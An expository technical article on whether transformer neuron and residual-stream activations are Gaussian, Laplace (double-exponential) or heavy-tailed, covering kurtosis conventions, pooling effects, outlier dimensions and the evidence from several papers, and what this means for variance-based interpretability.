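# Heavy-tailed and double-exponential activations in transformer neurons, and what they mean for variance-based analysis

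## What an activation distribution is, and the curves it is compared with

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost every current language model, computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it predicts the next word of a text. Recording one of these activations at every position in a large body of text gives its distribution, which shows how often different values occur. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers, usually summarises such a distribution by its variance. Variance is a good summary of a bell curve, but many activations do not follow one. They are close to zero on most text and take large values more often than a bell curve of the same variance allows. Their histograms often resemble a Laplace distribution, also called double-exponential because it consists of two exponential curves placed back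 to back.

### Which numbers count as neurons

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it in two steps. An attention block first brings in information from other tokens. A feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length.

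"Neuron" without further qualification means one of those hidden values. In GPT-2, and in the replications of it that Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, study, a neuron has the value

a = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the normalised residual vector, w holds the neuron's input weights, b is a constant and σ is the activation function. The quantity in brackets is the pre-activation. Older models use ReLU, which is max(0, z), or GELU, which is z times the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The choice constrains the histogram before any data come in. A ReLU neuron is exactly zero whenever its pre-activation is negative, and a GELU neuron never goes below about −0.17, so neither can follow a symmetric curve with long tails on both sides. Their pre-activations can.

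Most recent models use gated neurons instead. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe them, each has two sets of input weights. One produces a gate g, the other an "up-projection" u, and the neuron's value is

a = s(g)·u

In the SwiGLU variant, s(g) is g times the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−g)), a function called SiLU or Swish; in GeGLU, s is GELU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. Because u can have either sign, a gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so its distribution can be two-sided. The neuron can also be near zero, either because the gate is nearly closed or because u is small. *Prox* (2026), which deals with skipping unimportant MLP channels, gives separate names to u, s(g) and their product.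 Plots of "MLP activations" from a gated model should make the same distinction, since in SwiGLU s(g) never falls below about −0.28, while the other two quantities have no lower bound.

Attention blocks also have neurons. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it can attend to. An attention neuron is one coordinate of that average, before a final matrix writes it back to the residual stream. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) chose attention neurons over MLP neurons because attention neurons have no activation function that favours positive values.

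Finally, some work plots the coordinates of the residual stream itself. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain why these coordinates ought to be arbitrary. Every read from or write to the stream goes through a matrix, so rotating the stream and undoing the rotation in the matrices would give the same model with different coordinates. The same argument applies inside an attention head, but not to MLP neurons, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. In trained models, however, some coordinates do stand out. In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached absolute values above 6 somewhere in a test batch.

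### One table, three distributions

Suppose a model has four neurons and reads four tokens, with these made-up values:

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 1 | −1 | 1 | 10 |
| cat | −1 | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| sat | 1 | 1 | −1 | 10 |
| down | −1 | −1 | 1 | −10 |

"The distribution of activations" could mean the distribution of the values in a column (one neuron over many tokens), in a row (one token over all neurons or coordinates), or of all sixteen numbers together. A column gives the per-neuron distribution, and all sixteen numbers give the pooled distribution.

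Four summary numbers recur in the literature. The mean μ is the average of the activations x. The variance σ² is the average of (x − μ)², and the standard deviation σ is its square root. Kurtosis is the average of (x − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴. It is 3 for a Gaussian and grows when a few values lie many standard deviations from the mean.

Every column of the table has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible, because all its values are equally far from the mean. The variance is 1 for the first three neurons and 100 for the fourth. Every row has a variance of about 18.2 and a kurtosis of 2.25. The pooled numbers have a variance of 25.75 and a kurtosis of about 3.8, above the Gaussian value of 3. No neuron takes a value that is extreme relative to its own spread, so the extreme values in the pooled histogram come only from neuron 4's larger scale.

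Published work uses all three, and plots are often labeled "activations" with no indication of which one they show. Gurnee and colleagues compute skew and kurtosis for each neuron's pre-activations over 100 million tokens. A neuron's distribution also depends on the text, and *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports similar statistics separately for each dataset. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a 2023 post by Eric Winsor and "beren", shows a histogram of the residual stream in GPT2-medium with the coordinates pooled. Pochinkov and colleagues write that most attention neurons are "roughly Gaussian or double-exponential", and the figure they cite shows an average over all the neurons in a RoBERTa layer beside two atypical single neurons. The average can't show which of the two shapes a typical neuron has, because averaging Gaussians of different widths gives a sharper peak and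 longer tails than any one Gaussian.

Row-wise kurtosis needs the most care. Elhage and colleagues compute it for each token over the residual-stream coordinates, then average over tokens, to test whether the coordinates are arbitrary, in which case the result should be 3. The result was far higher, but it fell almost exactly to 3 after they applied a random rotation. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also takes kurtosis over coordinates, at each layer and token position, and reports reducing it from 1,657 to 3.1 with a new optimiser and a modified attention function. A figure like 1,657 can't be compared with per-neuron kurtosis. Kaul and colleagues show in a simplified model that when one of D coordinates dominates, row-wise kurtosis grows in proportion to D, so wider models score higher for the same pattern. A coordinate that holds the same huge value on every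 token would also raise row-wise kurtosis, even though it has no variance over tokens.

### Reading a kurtosis figure

Conventions for kurtosis differ even when the distribution is clear. Many authors subtract 3, so that a Gaussian scores zero, and call the result excess kurtosis. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) subtracts 3 but calls the result kurtosis. It also computes kurtosis over the vocabulary, to find neurons whose output weights act on few words, so its figures do not describe activations. *CRANE* (2026) does not subtract 3, and ranks neurons by the kurtosis of a relevance score.

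A high kurtosis cannot show that a neuron has a Laplace-like cusp at zero. Both of those papers describe kurtosis as partly a measure of how sharp the peak is, but statisticians have rejected that reading. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that kurtosis reveals virtually nothing about the peak and has one unambiguous interpretation, the extremity of the tails. Kurtosis is the mean of Z⁴, where Z is a value's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Values within one standard deviation of the mean have a Z⁴ between 0 and 1 whatever the peak looks like, while a single value at Z = 10 has a Z⁴ of 10,000.

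The fourth power also makes kurtosis estimates unstable. Vidmar and Vratanar (2025), in *Severe problems with kurtosis*, drew 100,000 samples from each of several known distributions. For the lognormal, which is strongly skewed, the great majority of joint skewness and kurtosis estimates were very far from the true values, even with 1,000 observations per sample. Per-neuron studies with millions of tokens can estimate kurtosis more reliably, though neighbouring tokens are not independent observations.

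### Four reference curves

The Gaussian, or normal, density is

f(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

The Gaussian is the default comparison because a pre-activation is a sum of many weighted terms, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a Gaussian. According to *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, the assumption that pre-activations are Gaussian is very common in the theory of untrained networks and can be justified when the number of neurons per layer tends to infinity, but both theory and experiment challenge it at finite width.

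The Laplace density replaces the squared distance from the centre with the plain distance:

f(x) = exp(−|x − μ| / b) / (2b)

The scale b sets the width, and the variance is 2b². The curve has a sharp corner at μ, and its kurtosis is 6.

The logistic density looks like a Gaussian near the centre and like a Laplace far from it. With z = (x − μ)/c and c as the scale,

f(x) = exp(−z) / (c(1 + exp(−z))²)

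The logistic distribution has a rounded top and a kurtosis of 4.2. It is a candidate because Matt Levinson, following up the *Basic Facts* post, found that it described residual-stream activations better than a Gaussian.

Student's t has an extra parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, which controls the tails. Centred at zero with unit scale, it is

f(x) = C(1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

where the constant C makes the total probability 1. For large ν it is nearly Gaussian. For small ν its tails fall off so slowly that the usual summaries fail: the variance is finite only for ν above 2, and the kurtosis only for ν above 4.

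These curves are hard to tell apart on an ordinary histogram because they differ in the tails, where the bars are too short to see. Plotting the logarithm of the density makes the differences visible. The Gaussian becomes a downward-opening parabola, which gets steeper towards the edges. The Laplace becomes two straight lines with slopes of 1/b and −1/b that meet at a sharp peak. The logistic also has straight arms, but its peak is rounded. Student's t has arms that flatten with distance from the centre.

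*Curve Detectors*, a 2020 study of a vision network by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, applies this test to one neuron that responds to curved lines. The neuron's pre-activation averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. On a log plot, the positive part follows an exponential distribution. This shows an exponential tail on one side, for one neuron in a network that is not a transformer. A Laplace distribution also needs a matching tail on the other side and a peak where the two meet. The test is also less reliable near the edges of a plot, where each bin may hold only one or two tokens. A gently bending t curve can also look straight over the range that the data cover.

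### Two senses of "heavy-tailed"

In the interpretability literature, "heavy-tailed" usually means having more extreme values than a Gaussian of the same variance. Kaul and colleagues use it this way when they give the exponential distribution as an example. The Laplace, logistic and Student's t distributions are also heavy-tailed in this sense.

"Heavy-tailed" has a stricter meaning in probability theory. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart define a distribution as heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of any exponential. Formally, the probability of exceeding x, divided by exp(−λx), must be unbounded as x grows, for every positive λ. A Laplace centred at zero exceeds a positive x with probability ½exp(−x/b). Dividing this by exp(−λx) with λ = 1/b leaves the constant ½, so the Laplace is light-tailed. Its moments are all finite, and the average of |x|ⁿ is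 n!·bⁿ. Student's t exceeds x with a probability that shrinks like x to the power −ν, which is slower than any exponential, so it is heavy-tailed in this sense for every finite ν.

Kurtosis does not separate heavy-tailed distributions from double-exponential ones. A Student's t with six degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, has a kurtosis of 6, the same as the Laplace (double-exponential) distribution.

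The strict definition of a heavy tail can never apply to an MLP neuron. Layer normalisation limits the length of the vector that the neuron reads, so w·x cannot exceed a fixed bound, and any distribution with a bounded range is light-tailed, as *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) points out. The distinction between heavy and light tails still matters for the curve fitted over the observed range. If that curve is a Laplace, a variance estimated from tokens settles as the sample grows. For a t curve with ν between 2 and 4, the variance exists, but the estimate keeps jumping whenever a new extreme value arrives. A neuron whose distribution resembles such a t curve up to its bound will behave much the same way for any practical sample.

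### Why interpretability relies on variance

Variance is appealing largely because it is convenient. Variances along perpendicular directions add up to a total, and rotating the coordinates leaves that total unchanged. Principal component analysis uses both facts. It finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the next perpendicular one, and so on, and assigns each a share of the total. When researchers train a second network to rebuild a model's activations, they commonly score it by the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the target. A network that always outputs the mean scores 1. Variance is also used to rank neurons, because it equals the average squared change from replacing a neuron's value with its mean, so a low-variance neuron looks safe to remove. Correlation depends on variance too, since its denominator contains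 standard deviations. Gurnee and colleagues use correlation to match neurons across separately trained copies of GPT-2, and found that 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT2-medium model had a close enough partner in the other copies to count as universal.

All of these scores weight a value by its square. In the table above, a reconstruction that copied neuron 4 perfectly and output zero for the other three would explain 97% of the variance. How good that reconstruction is depends on how the rest of the model uses neurons 1 to 3, which variance does not measure.

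The Laplace shape alone does not make variance a bad way to rank neurons. If every neuron's activations followed a Laplace distribution centred at zero, variance and mean absolute value would rank the neurons in the same order, because the scale b determines both. The two rankings can disagree when the shape differs from neuron to neuron. For example, a neuron that is 0 on 99% of tokens and 10 on the rest has a variance of 0.99 and a mean absolute value of 0.1. A neuron that alternates between 1 and −1 has almost the same variance, 1, but its mean absolute value is also 1.

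## Observation: histograms and fitted curves

Researchers have to measure whether the neurons in a real model share one distribution shape. Most published measurements are histograms, sometimes with a fitted curve, and most of the histograms combine values from hundreds or thousands of neurons or coordinates. A few studies look at neurons individually and find less uniform shapes.

### The residual stream in GPT-2 and Pythia

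In January 2023 a post on the internals of the GPT-2 models described their residual-stream activations as "nearly Gaussian" apart from some extreme outliers. The evidence was a handful of histograms from GPT-2 medium, each pooling the model's 1,024 coordinates over the tokens of a sequence, just after an attention block. The post included no fitted curve or statistical test. It attributed the shape to the central limit theorem, since a residual coordinate is a sum of contributions from many parts of the model and such sums tend towards a Gaussian.

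Several readers replied that the tails were too long. One fitted curves to the published plots and found that exponential decay matched them well and a Gaussian did not. Another, drawing on unpublished work, put the tails between a Gaussian's exp(−x²) and a Laplace's exp(−x), usually closer to the Laplace. This reader proposed the logistic distribution as a better model but warned that the shape depends on the direction measured. Activations along random directions in the residual stream probably look more Gaussian, because each direction mixes many coordinates. Along the directions that sparsely firing neurons read, the distribution is often bimodal or strongly skewed. A third reader pointed out that a mixture of Gaussians with the same mean and different variances would look just like the plots, and that Student's t distribution is one such mixture.

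A 2024 follow-up fitted curves systematically instead of judging by eye. It covered three sizes of GPT-2 and three models from the open Pythia family (160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the text, producing 200 sentences for every combination of ten subjects and twelve attributes, such as an angry tone, all lower case, or Japanese. For each model, layer and combination, the author pooled all the residual-stream values and fitted a range of candidate curves to them.

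In the Pythia models, the logistic distribution or one of two closely related distributions, the generalised logistic and the hyperbolic secant, fitted best in 85% of cases. Student's t fitted best in 7.4%, with 2 to 3.7 degrees of freedom, too few for a finite kurtosis. Activations in the GPT-2 models had heavier tails. Student's t with few degrees of freedom fitted best in 37% of cases, and logistic-type curves in roughly 42%.

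These results support the readers who saw exponential tails, since the logistic and hyperbolic secant distributions both have them, but they do not support the sharp corner at the centre of a Laplace distribution. The candidates included the generalised normal family, which contains the Gaussian and the Laplace as special cases. That family and the "crystal ball" curve, a Gaussian with a power-law tail on one side, together fitted best in only 4.7% of the Pythia cases.

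The percentages count fits, and each fit pools every coordinate in a layer, so "85%" does not mean that 85% of coordinates are logistic. Many fits are of the same layer on slightly different text. A ranking identifies only the best of the candidate distributions, which may still fit the data poorly.

Close up, the pooled distributions had small extra bumps on both sides of the main peak, a sign that no single smooth curve is adequate. The author located them by smoothing the histogram and running a peak-finding algorithm, with settings more likely to miss a real bump than to report a false one. The bumps were clearest for Japanese text, especially in early layers. The last layer of Pythia-160m was an extreme case, with two almost perfectly symmetric humps. The author found none of the isolated outliers that the 2023 post had described, and suggested that those outliers were in fact the small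 bumps.

A coordinate whose value stays far from zero on nearly every token would produce such a bump. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, so each one supplies 0.13% of the pooled values, enough for a visible bump if that coordinate's values are all close together. Refitting without the suspect coordinates would show whether this is the cause.

### Outlier dimensions and the rotation test

The 2023 post had already found that the outliers stay in the same coordinates. In a slice of GPT-2 small's activations covering 64 coordinates and 64 tokens, one strongly positive coordinate and one strongly negative one stood out across tokens and blocks. This is odd because the residual stream's coordinates should be arbitrary.

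Elhage and colleagues based their kurtosis test on this expectation. If a model had no preferred coordinates, each feature it represents would point in a random direction. The standard way to generate a random direction is to draw every coordinate independently from one Gaussian and rescale the vector. Adding several such directions again gives Gaussian coordinates, so the coordinates of any one token should look like a Gaussian sample, with a kurtosis of 3. But a model with preferred coordinates could also produce a kurtosis of 3 if its features had Gaussian values.

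The fall to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation is mainly a check on the method. A random rotation turns any fixed vector into a random direction, and in 1,280 dimensions the coordinates of a random direction have an expected kurtosis of 3 × 1280/1282, or about 2.995. The high kurtosis before the rotation is the informative result. It means that the heavy tails across a token's coordinates depend on the choice of axes, since the same vector looks Gaussian after a rotation that preserves its length and information.

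Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. Layer normalisation treats coordinates individually to a small degree, so they trained a model with a version that does not. The tails remained and were, if anything, heavier. Rounding error was another possible cause, since a computer loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes, and a model might gain by keeping them in separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model's residual stream, and adjusting its weights to match, barely changed its loss.

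The most revealing experiment placed fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers during training. In one model, every layer used the same rotation. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the rotated coordinates in which the layers computed were about as heavy-tailed as in an ordinary model. In a second model, every read and every write had its own rotation, and the heavy tails almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one. The outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers train in the same coordinates, and a model of this size does not need them. The researchers provisionally attribute the outliers to Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales the update to each weight separately and so favours the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

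*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports a much larger kurtosis, 271, at layer 11 of BERT-base. In that layer, the top 1% of channels held 55% of the energy, meaning the sum of squared activations. BERT-base is an older model with 110 million parameters that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Kaliaperumal fine-tuned it to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and took the statistics from one training run and 64 validation examples. At the embeddings, where the model turns tokens into vectors, the kurtosis was 9 and the top 1% of channels held 15% of the energy. Both numbers rose with depth, reaching 73 and 37% at layer 4.

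One per cent of BERT-base's 768 channels is about eight, and even one channel can make the pooled kurtosis very large. Suppose one channel held 55% of the energy by taking the same large value on every token, and the other 767 were Gaussian with equal variances. The kurtosis of the pooled values would be about 233. A kurtosis like 271 can therefore arise without any channel being heavy-tailed over tokens, and it does not establish a power law. Kaliaperumal assumes power-law tails when deriving why 8-bit rounding fails on these activations, but does not estimate an exponent from the data.

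### Inside the attention and MLP blocks

The clearest support for the Laplace description comes from the neurons inside the blocks. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) developed TEAL, which speeds up a model by setting small activations to zero. To see whether there were enough small activations, they ran Llama-3-8B on web text and plotted histograms at layers 8, 16 and 24 of its 32 layers. At each layer they recorded the vector that enters the attention block, the attention neurons, the vector that enters the MLP, and the gated MLP neurons. All four had a single peak near zero. The vectors that enter the blocks looked Gaussian, and the neurons inside looked Laplacian.

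Liu and colleagues drew the best-fitting Gaussian or Laplace curve over each histogram but did not measure how well it fitted. They describe the shapes as a qualitative observation and don't try to explain them. Each histogram pools the values from all the neurons at a location, which for the MLP means 14,336 neurons. Pooling is right for their purpose because TEAL applies one cut-off to all the neurons at a location, and the pooled distribution determines what share of the values falls below it. But the pooled histogram is weak evidence about the shape of any single neuron's distribution.

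Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) have since observed the Gaussian half of the finding in other models. In *Expected Attention*, they plotted hidden states and queries (the vectors that determine which tokens an attention head attends to) for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. Both were roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers, though they too judged the fit by eye. Their method saves memory by predicting how much future tokens will attend to a stored one. This requires the average of an exponential function of the query, which has a simple formula if queries are Gaussian. They cite Liu and colleagues for the Laplace-like shape inside the blocks but do not test it, since their method does not need it.

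These plots appear to conflict with the 2024 fits, which favoured logistic curves for the residual stream. The difference may be mostly one of method, because a logistic curve can look Gaussian on an ordinary histogram. The models and measurement points also differ. The vector that enters a block in Llama has been normalised, while the 2024 fits used the stream as it left each layer.

A second source for attention neurons is a set of histograms from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Based on these, Pochinkov and colleagues call most neurons roughly Gaussian or double-exponential. Most are also centred on zero, but one of the two atypical neurons in the plots has two peaks, neither of them at zero. The paper describes such neurons as a minority but doesn't give their number, or how many of the others are Gaussian and how many are double-exponential.

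Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that a neuron has a default activation, usually zero, and that its activation moves away from this value when the input contains something relevant to it. When a neuron's histogram has two peaks, the mean can fall between them, at a value the neuron almost never takes. This is one reason they tried replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value instead of its mean.

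### How pooling can produce a Laplace

Pooling gave the four-neuron table heavier tails than any of its neurons had, and the size of the effect is easy to work out in general. Suppose a layer has n neurons, all centred on zero, and neuron i has variance vᵢ and kurtosis κᵢ. In the pool, the average of x² is the mean of the variances, and the average of x⁴ is the mean of κᵢvᵢ². Therefore

pooled kurtosis = mean(κᵢvᵢ²) / (mean(vᵢ))²

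If every neuron is Gaussian, all the κᵢ are 3 and the formula becomes

pooled kurtosis = 3(1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the variances divided by their mean. When all the neurons have the same variance, c is 0 and the pool has the Gaussian value of 3. When c² is 0.4, the pool has a kurtosis of 4.2, the same as a logistic distribution. When c is 1, it has a kurtosis of 6, the same as a Laplace.

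If the variances of the Gaussian neurons follow an exponential distribution, the pooled distribution is exactly a Laplace, so it matches the whole curve and not just the kurtosis. Neurons with very small variances produce the sharp corner because their values pile up around zero, and neurons with large variances produce the tails, which are straight on a log plot.

The neurons don't have to be very unequal for this to happen. If their variances are exponentially distributed, a neuron at the 90th percentile has about 22 times the variance of one at the 10th, or less than five times the standard deviation. The top 1% of neurons hold about 5.6% of the energy. In the BERT model that Kaliaperumal measured, the top 1% of channels held 15% even at the embeddings. The comparison is loose, because those are residual-stream channels and part of their energy may come from non-zero means, but it suggests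 that differences of this size are ordinary.

A good Laplace fit to pooled values is evidence against each neuron following a Laplace distribution, unless the neurons all have about the same scale. By the same formula, if every neuron followed a Laplace, the pooled kurtosis would be 6(1 + c²), which is above 6 unless all the variances are equal. With c = 1 it would be 12, and the pooled histogram would have a visibly sharper peak and longer tails than a Laplace. So if the pooled MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B follow a Laplace and their variances differ, the individual neurons must have lighter tails than a Laplace on average, where neurons with large variances get more weight.

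Subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before pooling removes most of the problem. Even then, a pool of Gaussian neurons and very heavy-tailed ones could resemble a Laplace distribution that describes neither group, so fitting each neuron separately is safer.

Even a single neuron's distribution can be a mixture of different widths, because its values over a large body of text come from code, news, Japanese and so on, and their spread may differ from one kind of text to another. A heavy tail produced this way would still be a property of the neuron, whereas one that comes only from combining different neurons is a property of the layer.

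### Neurons measured one at a time

The most direct evidence for a Laplace-like neuron comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which plots the values of a single gated neuron, number 4865 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The histogram has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides, and a mixture of Laplace distributions fits it better than a Gaussian does.

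In the same neuron, nearly all large values occurred when the gate input was positive. The up-projection u was then positive about as often as negative, which is why the distribution has two tails.

The comparison is a weak test of the Laplace shape. A mixture has more adjustable parameters than a single Gaussian, so it would probably fit better even if the true distribution were something else. A mixture of Gaussians with the same number of components would have been a fairer alternative, and it might well have fitted about as closely, since a Laplace distribution is itself a mixture of Gaussians. The comparison does show that this neuron's activations are not Gaussian.

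Shabalin and Piotrowski go on to describe neuron activations in general as sharply peaked at zero with heavy tails on both sides. Their paper includes histograms of 16 more neurons, with counts on a logarithmic scale, but Gemma 3 4B has almost 350,000 neurons (34 layers of 10,240). The neurons shown aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose ones whose output weights closely match those of a feature in a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. They also dropped the first eight tokens of each document because those tokens produced extreme negative activations, and keeping them would have made the tails longer.

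Broader surveys of single neurons exist, but they measure pre-activations. Gurnee and colleagues' survey covers every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160m. The great majority of these neurons had no close partner in other copies of the model, and those neurons usually had a skew (a measure of asymmetry) of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3. Both values match a Gaussian, whereas a Laplace has a kurtosis of 6.

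The universal neurons are the exception, with very high skew and kurtosis. They make up about 1.2% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium, 1.3% in Pythia-160m and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Their pre-activations are negative on most tokens and occasionally very positive. Many respond to something specific, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. Their distributions are heavy-tailed in the loose sense, but the long tail is only on the positive side, so a Laplace distribution does not describe them either.

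In these models, then, the typical pre-activation looks Gaussian, not double-exponential. This result does not carry over to the neurons' final values, because the activation function changes the shape of the distribution. Applying ReLU to a standard Gaussian pre-activation gives a distribution with a kurtosis of about 5.4, close to the Laplace value of 6, but with no negative values and an upper tail that is still Gaussian. A kurtosis near 6 can therefore come from a distribution that looks nothing like a Laplace, and a paper that reports kurtosis should specify whether it was measured before or after the activation function.

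Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied neurons that depart from the Gaussian in a different way. They rescaled each neuron's pre-activations to mean 0 and variance 1 and computed the Wasserstein distance to a standard Gaussian, which is roughly the average distance probability must move to turn one histogram into the other. The neurons with the largest distances are called Wasserstein neurons. They studied Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In the last three, which have gated neurons, they measured the input to the gate.

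In models with smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, the irregular part of a Wasserstein neuron's distribution is mostly on the negative side. For one such neuron in Pythia 1.4B, Kong and colleagues picked out pairs of tokens with similar inputs but very different outputs. In eight of the ten most widely separated pairs, both outputs were negative, one much more so than the other. Many of the pairs involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In OPT 1.3B, which uses ReLU, the irregular part was on the positive side.

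When the researchers set only the negative pre-activations to zero in the 2% of neurons with the largest distances in each layer, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) doubled in Llama and Mistral. Clamping the top 1% in the same way damaged grammar more than clamping a much larger number of near-Gaussian neurons, even when both changes raised perplexity by the same amount. An accurate description of the typical neuron can therefore leave out some of the neurons the model most depends on.

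Kurtosis would not reliably find Wasserstein neurons. A neuron whose activations form two equal, narrow peaks has a large Wasserstein distance, but its kurtosis is close to 1, below that of a Gaussian. Wasserstein neurons can stand out for any irregularity in their distribution, including one near the middle, whereas the universal neurons of Gurnee and colleagues stand out for their rare extreme values.

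### Are most neurons double-exponential?

The evidence on shape varies in what it measures and in how it reaches its verdict:

| Source | Model | What it measures | Pooled? | Basis for the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 post | GPT-2 medium | Residual stream | Yes | By eye |
| 2024 follow-up | Three GPT-2 and three Pythia models | Residual stream | Yes | Ranking of fitted curves |
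| Pochinkov and colleagues | RoBERTa | Attention neurons | Layer average and two single neurons | By eye |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Inputs to both blocks, attention neurons, MLP neurons | Yes | By eye, with fitted curves |
| Devoto and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma3-12B | Hidden states and queries | Yes | By eye, with fitted Gaussians |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Gemma 3 4B | One gated MLP neuron | No | Laplace mixture against one Gaussian |
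| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia-160m | MLP pre-activations | No | Skew and kurtosis |
| Kong and colleagues | Pythia, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B | MLP pre-activations | No | Distance from a Gaussian |

None of these studies fits a Laplace (double-exponential) distribution to each neuron in a model and reports how many neurons it fits well. On this evidence, the claim that most transformer neurons are double-exponential has been illustrated but not measured. The two surveys that cover every neuron in a layer examine only values before the activation function and compare them only with a Gaussian. The sources that mention a Laplace distribution rely on pooled values, a single neuron, or wording that could mean either Gaussian or double-exponential.

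The evidence better supports the weaker claim that, across several model families, values inside the attention and MLP blocks and in the residual stream are often concentrated near zero, with more extreme values than a Gaussian of the same variance would have. In the 2024 fits to the residual stream of small GPT-2 and Pythia models, the pooled tails are also usually exponential or heavier. For the pre-activations of ungated neurons, the per-neuron evidence instead suggests a Gaussian for most neurons and a long one-sided tail for a few. The Laplace description may still hold for gated neurons, which most recent models use. The Gemma neuron is consistent with it, and so are the pooled Llama histograms if the neurons in a layer have similar scales.

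Settling the matter would take little computing. One could draw a few thousand neurons at random from each of several models and fit a Gaussian, a logistic, a Laplace and a Student's t to each neuron's final values on one set of documents. One could then compare how well the fitted curves predict its values on another set. The second set should consist of whole documents, because neighbouring tokens are too similar for an independent check. This would give a percentage for each curve, layer and model, and a count of the neurons that none of the four curves describes well.

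## Theory: why activations peak at zero and have exponential tails

Several mechanisms could produce the heavy tails inside the blocks and in the residual stream. They differ in where the tails should appear and whether they should appear only after training.

### Sums of many terms

A pre-activation is a sum with one term for each residual-stream coordinate, so it has hundreds or thousands of terms. The central limit theorem predicts a nearly Gaussian sum if the terms are roughly independent and no small group of them dominates. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, derive an exact version of this for kurtosis. Let

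y = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_d u_d

where the uᵢ are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis γ, and the squares of the weights aᵢ add up to 1. Expanding y⁴ and averaging removes every term with an odd power of some uᵢ, which leaves

excess kurtosis of y = γ(a₁⁴ + a₂⁴ + … + a_d⁴)

If all the weights are equal, the bracket is 1/d. With 4,096 terms, even if each has an excess kurtosis of 1,000, the sum's excess kurtosis is only 0.24. But if one term supplies half the variance, its a⁴ is 1/4, so it contributes a quarter of its excess kurtosis to the sum, however many other terms there are.

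Rare features can therefore make the Gaussian approximation inaccurate. A feature that is present on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, has an excess kurtosis of about 95. If it supplies half the variance of a pre-activation and the rest is Gaussian, the pre-activation has an excess kurtosis of about 24. This falls to about 1 if the feature supplies a tenth of the variance, and to about 0.01 if it supplies a hundredth.

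The survey by Gurnee and colleagues fits this picture if many features contribute a little to a typical neuron, while a single feature dominates a universal one. The universal neurons also have unusually large weights and a large negative bias b. The bias explains why they are usually off, but adding a constant only shifts a distribution, so their high kurtosis must come from a long tail in w·x.

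The central limit theorem can also fail to apply when the terms are dependent. If all the terms are small on some tokens and large on others, adding more terms does not make the sum Gaussian. The sum may be Gaussian among tokens of the same scale, but over all tokens it is a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians.

### Mixtures of narrow and wide Gaussians

Suppose each token sets a variance V, which follows an exponential distribution with mean m, and the activation X is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance V. This mixture of Gaussians is exactly a Laplace distribution. The simplest proof uses the average of exp(tX), which determines the distribution of X if it is known for all t near zero.

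For a fixed V, the average of exp(tX) is exp(t²V/2). Averaging this over the exponential distribution of V gives

1 / (1 − mt²/2)

For a Laplace with scale b, the two sides of the curve contribute

½ [1/(1 − bt) + 1/(1 + bt)] = 1 / (1 − b²t²)

The two expressions are the same when b² = m/2, so X is Laplace. *Representation for the Gauss-Laplace Transmutation* (Ding and Blitzstein, 2015) gives this proof and another that needs no integrals.

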